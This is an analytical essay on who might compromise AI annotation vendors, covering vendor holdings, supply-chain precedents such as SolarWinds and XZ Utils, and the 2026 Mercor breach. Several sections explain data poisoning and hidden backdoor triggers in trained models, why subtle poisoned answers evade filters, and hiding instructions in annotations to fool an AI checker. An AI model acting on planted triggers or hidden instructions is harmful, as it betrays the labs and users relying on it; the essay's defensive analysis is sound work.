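# Who might compromise an AI annotation vendor, and why

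## What an annotation vendor holds, and what it means to compromise one

An annotation vendor is a company that supplies AI labs with human-made training data. A lab here means a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that trains frontier AI models. The word "annotation" dates from a time when most of the work was labelling, such as marking pedestrians in street photographs so that a self-driving car's software could learn to find them. Vendors still label data, but the best-known ones, including Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Handshake and Turing, now also pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and bankers to write, grade and check material for language models.

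Labs give annotation vendors confidential information and then train on the data they return. An outsider who gained access to a vendor could learn what a lab is doing or change what its model learns. Who would want to do this, and who could, depends first on what a vendor holds and what counts as an attack.

### What labs buy

The simplest product is the example answer. An expert writes the reply a good model should give, and the lab trains its model to imitate it, a step called supervised fine-tuning. For a preference ranking, a worker compares answers to the same question and marks the better one. At Surge, the worker also explains the choice, according to Contrary Research, which writes company profiles for investors. The lab uses these rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people will like, and that model scores the chatbot's answers while the chatbot is being trained.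 *Feeding the machine* attributes ChatGPT's humanlike fluency to this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Vendors also write rubrics, which are scorecards that divide a good answer into points a grader can check. They hire people to grade models. They also hire people to try to make models break their safety rules, so that the lab can fix the weaknesses they find.

Vendors also hold RL environments, which Surge was marketing as its biggest product by August 2026. An RL environment is a simulated setting in which a lab trains a model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic or rubric-based grader scores the attempt, and the model is adjusted accordingly. According to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and labs for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, the environment determines what actions the model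 can take, such as running code, clicking buttons or searching files, and what happens when it takes them. Each task in the environment consists of an instruction and a grader. Their examples of environments include copies of Airbnb, Excel and a Bloomberg terminal, and a single copy of Excel might support hundreds of tasks.

### One task, from the order to the training run

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, gives the example of a lab that wants its model to make better PowerPoint slides. The lab asks a vendor for a working copy of PowerPoint in which the model can practise, and for a rubric for telling good slide decks from bad ones.

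The vendor splits the order between two groups. Developers, who may work in another country, build the copy. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reports that environment companies hire overseas programmers to imitate sites such as DoorDash and sell the imitations to labs for about $20,000 each. The vendor recruits people who know slides, such as management consultants and professional designers, for the rubric.

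There may be one or two more companies between the lab and the worker. Google's chain is one of the better documented because its workers have fought over pay. Fortune (2025) reported on a complaint in which a union said that GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese firm Hitachi, manages around 1,800 people who rate, label and train for Google's AI products. The Nation (2025) quotes a woman who works with those raters and estimates that there are as many as 12,000 such workers, spread over seven to ten contractors. Surge hires through a subsidiary called Data Annotation, whose website does not mention Surge.

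An individual annotator sees only a small part of this. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* follows a communications specialist who passed a video interview with an AI avatar and then worked on timed, self-contained tasks for a leading lab. The client later sharply cut the time allowed per task, and workers who exceeded it went unpaid. Software increasingly does the quality control on work like hers. In CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*, the chief executive of Snorkel AI, another vendor, said that experts design the tasks and rubrics while AI does much of the checking.

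The vendor often ships the finished environment as a Docker container, a bundle of software that runs the same way on any machine. Suppose the lab's model then makes 64 attempts at one slide deck, and three of them satisfy the rubric. A common type of training algorithm compares the attempts and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make it more likely to do what it did in those three. If all 64 fail or all 64 pass, the model learns nothing from the task, because no attempt did better than another. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent.

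In this loop, the model learns only from the scores and is never shown a good deck, so whoever writes the rubric has a large influence on what the model gets better at. ChinaTalk notes that a first version of a rubric can reward the wrong behaviour by mistake.

### What the vendor learns and stores

Anyone who reads a lab's order to an annotation vendor learns where the lab's model fails and what the lab means to fix next. 虎嗅's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), an account of Handshake's business, gives the example of a lab whose agent (a model that carries out a chain of steps with software tools) cannot handle a certain job in oil and gas. Handshake looks for people who have done that job, rebuilds the files and programs they work with, and writes tasks and scoring rules. More generally, Hovde (2025) says in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* that vendors work alongside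 their customers during training, which can give them substantial information about the models in development and the skills the labs are trying to improve. Barber and Denain found that one reason labs build environments in-house is to keep their training priorities confidential.

A vendor may also learn how good the model is, since it has to set tasks at a difficulty the model can sometimes manage. Workers who grade a model while the lab is still training it read output from a system the public cannot yet use.

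Vendors also store the detailed instructions that labs write for each project, and have not always kept them safe. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes a Business Insider investigation that found 85 Google Docs files, totaling thousands of pages, open to anyone with the link. They included at least seven confidential Google manuals, and outsiders could edit some of the files. Vendors hold other companies' source code too. According to ChinaTalk, they spend heavily on buying firms' code repositories, including old bugs and their fixes, to turn into coding tasks.

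Court filings and attackers' claims that followed the 2026 breach of Mercor give a rough inventory of what one vendor held. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists 939 gigabytes of the company's source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The identity documents matter first to the workers, who face fraud, but also to labs, because someone who holds them can more easily pass as a worker the vendor has already vetted.

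Environment companies often cannot tell what a lab does with their product. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" whether customers use his environments for reinforcement learning or to generate example solutions. A vendor can also hold rubrics, tasks and worker files without holding the model.

Two prices suggest how much a vendor's holdings are worth. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, puts Mercor's payments to its contractors at over $1.5 million a day, which is roughly what it would cost a competitor to have the same work done again. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that a lab pays four to five times more for an environment that the vendor promises to sell to nobody else, so most of the price of an exclusive environment is for keeping it from rivals.

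### The size of the business

Most vendors' revenue figures are gross and annualised, meaning that they scale a recent period up to a year and count the money before the vendor pays its workers. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* puts Handshake's AI-training revenue at nearly $1 billion on this measure. According to 虎嗅, about 60 to 70 per cent of that goes to the experts, leaving about $300 million.

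Mercor is larger. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, and in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* its chief executive, Foody (2026), claimed a network of more than five million experts. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reports that he also claimed $3 billion in gross annualised revenue, $250 million of sales in the latest month and over 100 customers. A firmer revenue figure comes from a financial document that The Information obtained. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarised the document as showing $614 million of revenue in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from companies that develop AI models.

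Estimates of the size of the whole market differ by more than a factor of ten. Contrary Research cites an estimate of $2.6 billion for 2026 and derives another of $35 billion to $70 billion from data centre spending. The higher estimate relies partly on a ratio supplied by the chief executive of Turing, a company that sells data. The $2.6 billion estimate looks too low, because Mercor, Handshake, Snorkel and the smaller vendor micro1 together report annualised revenues of nearly $5 billion. That total excludes Surge, which took in $1.2 billion in 2024.

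There are few buyers, and they spread their orders across vendors. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, found in public records that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 intermediary companies between them, including 18 used by Amazon. The big vendors each serve several competing labs at once, so an intruder at one vendor may find material from several labs, though probably not everything any one lab has ordered.

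### Theft, tampering and disruption

A vendor is compromised when someone other than the customer can use the vendor's access or output against the customer's interests. "Can" means that the person already has a way in, such as a working password, an open document or a worker who has taken a bribe. Someone who would still have to persuade a person at the vendor to help has not compromised it yet. Access that the customer has agreed to does not count while the people who hold it are doing the job they were given it for. Otherwise every vendor would count as compromised, since any employee who can open a rubric could also copy it.

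By this definition, Scale AI's open files were a compromise even if no rival or other attacker ever looked at them, because outsiders could read the instructions for a competitor's project and in some cases rewrite them.

An attacker can use the access in three ways. Theft copies the lab's data, plans or methods but leaves the training data unchanged, so the lab's model turns out exactly as it would have otherwise. The lab loses its advantage over competitors, including any exclusivity it paid for.

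Tampering means deliberately changing the data that the vendor delivers. The kind that worries people most is data poisoning, which changes training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may want a worse model or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Researchers have planted backdoors in experimental models. Backdoors are hard to catch because the model can pass a lab's usual tests if the lab does not know the trigger. Tampering also includes altering a vendor's test questions so that a lab overrates its own model, even though this leaves the model itself unchanged.

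Disruption stops or delays the vendor's deliveries. Hovde describes a foreign competitor that controls a vendor and withholds key datasets, which would slow American labs and might leave their models without knowledge of whole subjects. A strike also stops deliveries, as when workers at the Dublin offices of Covalen, a contractor to Meta, walked out in January 2026 over pay and union recognition. Strikes fall outside the definition of compromise because strikers withdraw their own labour and do not use the vendor's access or output against the customer.

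The forms can run together. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the 2026 breach, so a theft ended up interrupting deliveries as well.

### Bad data without an attacker

Most bad training data comes from ordinary mistakes rather than tampering. In 2022 Surge relabelled GoEmotions, a Google dataset of Reddit comments sorted by emotion, and judged 30 per cent of the labels severely wrong. (Surge sells labelling, so it had a reason to find fault.) Google had sent the comments to workers in India, who took some American slang at face value and labelled a sarcastic cheer for cold McDonald's food as love. The errors were innocent but not random, since the same kind of joke misled the labellers in the same way. Tampering is therefore hard to identify from the data alone, because a consistent slant in the labels can come from an attacker or from a workforce with a shared blind spot.

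Cheating for pay is deliberate, which brings it closer to tampering. A researcher at one of the newer labs asked Barber and Denain how anyone can make sure that contractors are "not just using LLMs" to do the work. Short deadlines and unpaid overruns like those Bianet describes make cheating more tempting. A contractor who cheats wants to earn the money with less effort, and the damage to the model is a side effect.

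A conflict of interest means that someone has a reason to misuse the vendor, and perhaps a channel for doing it. It can exist even if the data is sound and nobody has seen anything they shouldn't. Customers may act on the conflict alone, as several did when Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI. The purchase gave them grounds for caution, but it was not evidence of a compromise.

### Intent, capability and opportunity

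A threat actor is a person or group with the intent, the capability and the opportunity to cause a compromise.

Intent does not require ill will towards the lab. A criminal who sells stolen rubrics, for example, may have no opinion of it. A workable test of intent is whether the person's plan depends on harming the customer. Planting a backdoor does, whereas a worker who cheats for pay would be happy if the data turned out well.

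Capability means the skill, money and people the plan requires, and it varies greatly between the three forms. Copying a shared document takes almost none. Tampered data has to get past the vendor's checks (Data Annotation uses hidden quizzes, manual review and monitoring software) and then have the intended effect on a model whose training the attacker cannot see. Most people who could carry out a theft probably could not do this.

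Opportunity means a way in, such as an account, a job, a weak supplier or a shareholding. Vendors give many people this opportunity. Surge, for example, uses more than a million gig workers from 50 countries. Nearly all of them have no intent to compromise the vendor. A foreign intelligence service might have the intent and the capability but no way in. The danger comes when someone gains the element they lacked, for example when the service pays one of the workers to help it.

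### Three invented cases

Suppose a contractor has twenty minutes to write an expert answer and pastes in a chatbot's reply. By the test above, she is not a threat actor, and the vendor has a quality problem. The lab could still end up training its model on a competitor's output, which would be accidental distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model). If she pasted the lab's confidential question into the chatbot, another company also has a copy of it, which is a small, unintended leak. If somebody is paying her to paste in particular answers, she is a threat actor, specifically an insider (someone with legitimate access to the vendor's systems or tasks), and she is delivering tampered data.

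A project manager leaves for a competing vendor and takes a rubric with him. He had legitimate access and needed no special skill, but his plan works only if the rubric is useful to someone else. If a lab had paid for exclusive use of the rubric, this is theft, though the lab's training data is unchanged. If the vendor owned the rubric and was already selling it to anyone who wanted it, the vendor has lost property but the lab has lost very little, and calling this a compromise would be a stretch. The case is harder to classify if the manager takes no file but remembers which drafts failed. ChinaTalk describes vendors as a whole benefiting in this way, since a company that has built an environment for one lab avoids the same mistakes when it builds a similar one for a competitor. The first lab loses something real, but it is hard to call this theft when nobody has copied a document or broken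 a promise, and a definition that did so would cover every experienced employee.

A hypothetical investor in a vendor also owns part of a lab, sits on the vendor's board and has seen none of its customers' work. Similar arrangements exist. Google took a board seat at the vendor Labelbox when it first invested in 2019, according to Silva, who alleges no misuse of it. The hypothetical investor has a motive to compromise the vendor and an unusually good opportunity. Whether the vendor is already compromised depends on what access the board seat gives. If directors see only accounts and strategy papers, the investor would still need someone on the staff to hand over a customer's files, and so far there is only a conflict of interest. If directors can log in to the project folders, the vendor is compromised even if the investor has not opened any files, because a part-owner of a rival lab already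 has access to them.

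## The argument from SolarWinds and other supply-chain attacks

A supply-chain attack reaches its target through a supplier the target trusts. In the best-known example, the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020, Russian spies entered US government networks through a routine software update. AI labs also take in material from outside companies every day, so an attacker might be able to reach a lab through an annotation vendor in the same way.

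### The SolarWinds intrusion

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors an organisation's network and manages the devices on it. Orion needs broad access to do this, and many US government agencies used it. One of the main official accounts of the intrusion is *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

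The attackers were inside SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to the company's chief executive. (GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* (2021) had put the start at September 2019.) They first inserted harmless code into Orion to test whether it would reach customers. In February 2020 they inserted a backdoor the same way. "Backdoor" here has its older meaning of a malicious program that can give an intruder remote access to a computer, not hidden behaviour in a model.

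CrowdStrike, a security company that investigated the intrusion, found that the attackers had put a program on the machines that turn SolarWinds' source code into the finished product. When one of these machines started to build Orion, the program swapped one source file for an altered copy, then restored the original when the build was done, so programmers who looked at the source code saw nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the altered update with its digital signature, as it did every update, and customers' computers accepted it.

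SolarWinds told the US securities regulator that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version of its software. The backdoor lay idle for up to two weeks and then contacted the attackers, who chose the customers that interested them and left the rest alone. The White House later counted about 100 companies among those chosen, and the House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022) gives the number of federal agencies as nine. The attackers therefore pursued less than 1% of the customers who had installed the backdoor.

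FireEye, a security company that used Orion, found the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA alerted the rest of the government that month. By then the attackers had been in SolarWinds' network for nearly two years, and customers had been running the altered software for about nine months. The US government blamed Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, which denied it. Four US agencies jointly described the purpose as intelligence gathering. Public accounts describe the attackers reading and copying material but do not describe them destroying any.

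### XZ Utils and NotPetya

The attackers in the XZ Utils case gained access by volunteering on the project rather than breaking in. XZ Utils is a free compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, and for years a single unpaid programmer maintained it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that he was slow and pressed him to share the work, and Jia Tan eventually gained the authority to publish new versions. In February 2024 Jia Tan published one with a hidden backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on affected servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it about a month later because logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. By then it had mostly reached test editions of Linux. Jia Tan's identity and purpose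 remain unknown.

At an annotation vendor, the equivalent would be a person who does honest work until the vendor trusts them to review other people's.

NotPetya was a destructive attack. In June 2017 attackers took over the update system of M.E.Doc, a tax-accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used, and sent its customers malicious software that scrambled their disks. The software displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the files. It spread from Ukrainian offices into the networks of multinationals, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and a White House estimate put the damage at more than $10 billion. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. The attackers probably chose M.E.Doc because anyone who used it did business in Ukraine, so compromising it would reach the victims they wanted. They had little control over how far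 the software spread, and it also harmed Russian companies.

### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to annotation vendors, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI labs are hard targets.
2. Labs trust their annotation vendors.
3. Vendors are less well defended than labs.
4. One vendor serves several labs.
5. Therefore, a capable attacker will go through the vendor.

Labs put effort into protecting their models. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that Anthropic describes using more than 100 security controls to protect its model weights. That is the company's own count, and it is weak evidence of how well the controls work. More importantly, a vendor usually has no reason to hold the weights. Strong protection around them pushes an attacker towards the vendor only if the attacker would settle for something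 else or could use the vendor to get into the lab.

SolarWinds gives this premise limited support, because the government agencies that the SVR entered were not especially hard targets. As of November 2021, agencies had not fully carried out about 900 of the roughly 3,700 cybersecurity recommendations that GAO had made since 2010. A few months after the SolarWinds discovery, Microsoft reported that other attackers were getting into its Exchange email servers through previously unknown flaws. The White House attributed this to hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. Around 400,000 customers were at risk, including federal agencies, and the attackers had not needed to alter an update. So two capable states attacked some of the same kinds of target at around the same time, and only one of them went through a supplier's update.

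The premise about trust holds less strongly for annotation vendors than it did for Orion. Customers' computers installed the Orion update because it had a valid signature, and it then ran with wide access to the network. Few customers could have inspected the code first. A lab that buys ten thousand graded answers can read some of them, pay a second vendor to regrade a sample, and test the batch on a small model before using it on a large one.

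Labs have much less control over confidentiality. Once a lab has sent its instructions to a vendor, it cannot easily tell who opens them. Companies whose manuals were in Scale AI's open files discovered this. If the vendor uses subcontractors, the lab also may not know who the readers work for.

Vendors are plausibly less well defended than labs, and incidents such as Scale AI's open files support this. Mercor connected its 2026 breach to LiteLLM, an open-source package that attackers had tampered with, which makes the vendor itself the victim of a supply-chain attack. I would also expect a vendor's defences to be weak because it has to show its customers' tasks to large numbers of people it has met only online. However, public incidents probably make vendors look worse relative to labs than they are. Vendors hold identity documents and other personal data, and the law in many places requires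 a company that loses personal data to tell the people affected, while a lab that lost only its training plans might not have to tell anyone. I would be surprised if this difference in disclosure explained the whole gap.

 

When one vendor serves several labs, that helps an attacker more with theft than with tampering. A single break-in can yield several labs' instructions, much as a single altered update to Orion opened thousands of networks. Tampering with an order often reaches only one lab, because vendors often make orders for a single lab, whereas every Orion customer received the same product. The closest equivalent to Orion is an RL environment that a vendor sells to several labs without exclusivity. With a shared product, however, one suspicious customer can end the operation everywhere, as FireEye did.

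Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the vendor also has what the attacker wants or offers a route to it. A folder of rubrics may be all an attacker needs to learn what a rival lab is training for, but it is of little use to someone who wants model weights. The famous cases are also a biased sample, since people study SolarWinds because it worked and was detected. A more defensible conclusion is that a capable attacker will consider the vendor, and will tend to prefer it when the vendor already holds what they want.

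"Capable" also refers to a narrow group here. GAO's list of possible threat actors includes foreign intelligence services, disgruntled employees, vandals and sellers of counterfeit goods. SolarWinds is evidence about intelligence services, which can spend a year inside a supplier before shipping any malicious code.

### How far data resembles software

The most obvious difference is that a software update contains instructions that a computer carries out, whereas a label is a piece of text or a number, so an attacker can't use one to log in to a lab's systems. The Orion backdoor also reported back to the attackers, so they knew where it had worked. Someone who writes a poisoned answer gets no such report and has to wait for the finished model, then test it from outside, for example by typing the trigger into a public chatbot.

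This objection holds for labels but not for everything a vendor delivers. An RL environment is a program, and its automatic grader usually is too. Someone who altered the container at the vendor would have their own code running on the lab's machines, just as the SVR got its code running on customers' machines through Orion. How much they could do depends on how well the lab isolates its environments from the rest of its network. Labs already have a reason to isolate them, since a model in training may try all sorts of commands. Orion could not be isolated because its job was to monitor the network. A tampered environment is therefore probably a worse starting point for an intruder than Orion was, but a far better one than a label.

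Plain text can occasionally act like an instruction too. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in other countries, warns of indirect prompt injection, in which a model wrongly processes part of its data as an instruction. If a vendor uses AI to check its experts' work, an annotator could in principle get a bad answer approved by hiding an instruction in it, though this would not by itself give anyone access to the lab.

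Another objection is that good data dilutes bad data. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, recommends adding clean examples to "outnumber" the poisoned ones, so that the model in effect forgets them. The agencies say this works only if there are few poisoned examples.

A small number of altered examples can be a large share of the data on one subject. Suppose a lab has a million example answers, of which 500, all from one vendor, are about corrosion in oil pipelines. An attacker who alters 100 of those has changed 0.01 per cent of the whole collection but 20 per cent of the answers on pipeline corrosion. Clean data on other subjects may do little to correct the model on this one. A backdoor is even harder to dilute, because clean examples do not contain the trigger and so never show the model how it should respond to it. Experimenters have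 planted simple backdoors with a few hundred documents. A faulty grader applies the same rule to every attempt at the task, so its effect is not diluted in the ordinary sense.

Quality checks work better against careless tampering than against skilled tampering. NSA and its partners suggest software that finds statistically odd examples and removes them before training. This should catch an attacker who pastes the same strange phrase into hundreds of answers. It is less likely to catch a correct-looking answer that slightly favours one insecure way of writing code. In discussing public web datasets, the agencies concede that subtle edits that look valid to human reviewers are harder to defend against. However, subtler changes are also less certain to have the intended effect, and the attacker cannot test them beforehand on the lab's actual training run.

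### Espionage and sabotage

SolarWinds was an espionage operation, so it is better evidence that attackers would steal from an annotation vendor than that they would tamper with its work. The SVR altered Orion because the information it wanted was on the customers' networks. An annotation vendor already holds much of the information a spy would want, and the spy could copy the project instructions without altering anything. Such theft would not meet GAO's definition of a software supply-chain attack, which requires the attacker to corrupt the product before the vendor ships it.

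One reply is that the SVR's job is to spy, and other attackers have other aims. NotPetya shows that a state may use a supplier to do damage. Another is that access that allows theft often allows tampering too, as it did with some of Scale AI's open files, so an intruder who came to copy rubrics might later be told to change them.

Both replies have some force, but NotPetya is a poor precedent for data poisoning. It wrecked computers openly and within hours. Poisoned training data would have to produce a model that seems to work and that the lab keeps using, but that misbehaves in ways the attacker chose. Neither SolarWinds nor NotPetya involved anything like this, and the XZ Utils backdoor was a means of access. On tampering, these cases show that an attacker can alter a supplier's product without the supplier noticing, but not that anyone with this ability has wanted to corrupt a model.

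### What governments and researchers recommend

After SolarWinds, a 2021 US executive order promoted the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, so that buyers could see what they were installing. Governments have since extended this and other software security tools to AI data.

The May 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors and federal agencies. Much of it also fits a lab that buys from an annotation vendor, because the agencies define "data consumers" as technical staff who use data they did not produce or annotate. They advise cryptographically signing the original dataset and having each person who later changes it sign the change, and they explicitly include data for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also suggest that buyers consider requiring data providers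 to formally certify that their systems are free from known compromised data.

The agencies' worked examples involve public web data, not vendors. Some public datasets are lists of links, and an attacker can buy expired web addresses on the list and put new material there, in some cases for as little as $60. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself on a schedule, so an attacker can make edits just before the next copy. These examples show that poisoning can be cheap, but they don't require the attacker to get past a company's hiring, review or payment systems.

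SolarWinds is a useful test of the advice. Orion's signature was valid because the attackers had altered the product before SolarWinds signed it. For most of 2020, the company could also have certified in good faith that it knew of nothing wrong. NCSC-NZ and its partners acknowledge that signature checks do not cover changes made before the data's release. Signing by individuals is more promising for vendors because a lab could trace a bad batch to one account, although an attacker with a stolen account would sign under the owner's name.

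NSA and its partners also offer a rule of thumb for telling poisoning from data drift, the gradual change in a model's inputs after release. Slow changes in performance suggest drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones suggest an attack. The rule would not detect a backdoor until someone used the trigger.

The March 2026 guidance revises a document that Australia published in October 2025. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the changes and the seven agencies that joined the new version, from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, Britain and the United States (the NSA). One addition is advice to quarantine outside data by keeping it on isolated machines and scanning it before it enters internal systems. This directly addresses the SolarWinds problem for RL environments, because a scanner can look for malicious code, but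 it helps less with preference rankings.

The agencies also recommend testing a model's performance regularly, but warn that the comparison is worthless if someone has poisoned the reference data too. Vendors sell test questions as well as training data, so if a lab buys both from one company, the same intruder could tamper with both. The agencies further advise organisations to identify their suppliers' subcontractors and to write audit rights into contracts.

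The March guidance claims that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data. It cites earlier joint reporting on AI data security, apparently the May 2025 document. That document describes poisoning as something malicious actors do and reports what researchers showed to be possible, but it does not identify a victim or an attacker. The claim may rest on intelligence that the agencies cannot publish, but it is very weak public evidence that anyone has poisoned a lab's data through a vendor.

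Sherman says that ordinary security measures such as encryption, access controls and monitoring address a large share of AI data risks, including much theft, but do not help when the data was bad before it arrived. For that problem he recommends filtering the data, testing models for backdoors, and "Know Your Supplier" checks, which borrow from banks' checks on their customers. A buyer would find out who owns a supplier, where it is incorporated and how well it protects itself. The risks he names include hiring freelance data labellers who have previously been involved in illicit hacking.

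Sherman also comes close to the argument from SolarWinds in a hypothetical case. An American AI start-up has strong passwords and multifactor authentication, but its many vendors and contractors give a Chinese military hacker numerous ways in. The hacker wants to steal model weights, so this is again a case of theft. Sherman accepts that background checks are difficult when suppliers are opaque and data passes through many hands. Such checks would probably not have stopped Jia Tan, who arrived at XZ Utils with no known history and spent two years doing useful work.

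## Criminal groups: the 2026 breach of Mercor

In March 2026, criminals stole data from Mercor, an annotation vendor whose customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and offered it for sale. This is the best-documented attack on an annotation vendor so far. The thieves did not need to understand how labs train models, and they may not have been targeting an annotation vendor specifically.

### How criminals make money from a vendor

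A criminal threat actor here means one that wants money. It can extort the victim by demanding payment to keep stolen data private, or it can sell a copy to someone else.

A thief can extort a vendor with any data the vendor fears having published. Passport scans and Social Security numbers work well because publishing them brings lawsuits, and the thief doesn't need to understand annotation work to use them. Selling the data instead requires a buyer who can use it. A lab's project instructions might be worth a great deal to a competing lab and almost nothing to anyone else, so the thief has to find that buyer and convince them that the files are real. Selling a copy also makes extortion harder, because the vendor then has less reason to pay to keep the data private.

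A targeted attacker picks a victim and then looks for a way in, whereas an opportunistic attacker breaks in wherever possible and then looks for anything valuable. One difference is that an opportunist moves on to another company if the vendor's defences hold, while a targeted attacker keeps trying. Being harder to enter than most companies can be enough to protect a vendor from opportunists, but it will not stop someone who wants a particular lab's plans.

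### Lapsus$ before Mercor

A group calling itself Lapsus$ claimed the Mercor theft. The fullest public study of its earlier attacks is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The Board was a panel of US officials and private security experts that examined major attacks for the government.

Lapsus$ attacked dozens of companies and government agencies from late 2021 through 2022. Its eight to ten known members, some of them teenagers, were mainly in Britain and Brazil. Lapsus$ and similar groups bought stolen passwords from dealers, tricked employees into letting them in and took over phone numbers to intercept login codes. Lapsus$ stole source code and demanded payment, but rarely followed up on its demands. It also polled tens of thousands of followers on its public Telegram channel about whom to attack next.

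Money does not fully explain this behaviour. Lapsus$ said profit was its only motive, but researchers suspected that its members also sought notoriety and amusement, and in some cases had political motives. In chats, members expressed radical opposition to Brazil's pandemic policies, which may explain an attack on the country's health ministry. The Board received no evidence that the group had ties to a state.

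Lapsus$ and similar groups often reached their targets through outsourcing firms, which handle work such as customer support for other companies. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that companies did not always include these firms in their plans for managing risk. Tech Newsday's *Ditch SMS-based MFA, urges board investigating Lapsus$ gang's successful attacks* describes one of the Board's examples. In January 2022, Lapsus$ compromised the computer of a support contractor who worked for an outsourcing firm and used it to reach the privileged internal tools of the firm's client, which also provided services to other companies.

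An annotation vendor is a kind of outsourcing firm, with a large remote workforce and other companies' confidential work on its systems. But a support contractor often needs a login to the client's own tools, while an annotator may only need to see a task. The Board's cases are therefore good evidence that criminals will use an outsourcing firm to reach its clients, but weaker evidence that they want training data.

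When the Board published its report, Lapsus$ no longer seemed to be active under that name, although the Board could not rule out that members had joined other groups or rebranded. The people who used the name in 2026 may not be the people the Board studied.

### From a security scanner to Mercor

The Mercor breach began with Trivy, a free program that developers use to scan their software for security flaws. Hackers altered it so that it stole passwords. Projects that used Trivy included LiteLLM, a free library that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models in the same way.

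Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that they believe the attack came through their automated build system. In their account, the system ran Trivy on the code without specifying which version to download. It also held the credentials for publishing LiteLLM where every program running there could read them. The altered Trivy read the credentials, which gave the attackers the means to publish LiteLLM themselves.

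The attackers then uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers download libraries. This bypassed LiteLLM's release process, so, as with SolarWinds, anyone who inspected the project's source code would have found nothing wrong.

Accounts differ on the date of the upload. The Next Web and the first lawsuit against Mercor give 27 March, while LiteLLM's own incident report, *Security Update* (2026), gives 24 March at 10:39 UTC. The earlier date is almost certainly right. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), a running account for the security training organisation SANS, notes that LiteLLM had stopped publishing new versions by 25 March, which it would have had little reason to do before the attack.

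PyPI quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes. That was long enough to reach many companies, because programmers and automated systems download LiteLLM about 97 million times a month. At that average rate, there would be about 90,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though many would have been of older, safe versions. The malicious code searched each computer for passwords, access keys and cloud credentials, then sent them to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own.

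The security companies Wiz, Snyk and Datadog attribute the attack to a group called TeamPCP, though LiteLLM does not name a culprit. According to Hartman's summary of Wiz's findings, TeamPCP tests which stolen credentials still work and starts exploring the victims' cloud accounts within 24 hours. Whoever breached Mercor reportedly used a stolen credential for the company's VPN, the private connection that staff use to reach its internal network.

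On 30 March Lapsus$ claimed to have taken four terabytes of data from Mercor. How it got the data is unclear. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) cites Wiz researchers who believe that TeamPCP had recently begun to work with Lapsus$ and other extortion groups. TeamPCP had reportedly announced that it wanted such partners. Plausibly, TeamPCP collected credentials in bulk and Lapsus$ made money from some of them, but nobody has publicly shown how the two groups divided the work.

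The theft of credentials was opportunistic, since the malicious code went to anyone who installed LiteLLM at the wrong time. Whoever then used one of the many stolen credentials to enter Mercor may have recognised the company's name, or may just have found that the credential worked. An indiscriminate theft can still be followed by a deliberate choice of target, as when the SVR reached thousands of organisations through SolarWinds and then chose about a hundred. However, the other victims that hackers claimed in the same campaign included the drug maker AstraZeneca and the software company Databricks, neither of which had confirmed a breach by 1 April. That mix looks more like the work of people seeking anything they could sell than of people interested in AI training.

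### What Mercor confirmed

Mercor confirmed much less than Lapsus$ claimed. Its spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM, that its security team had moved promptly to contain the incident, and that outside experts were investigating. She declined to tell TechCrunch what data the intruders had accessed or whether the LiteLLM incident was connected to Lapsus$'s claim, according to Data Phoenix's *Mercor is the most recent victim of a cyberattack*.

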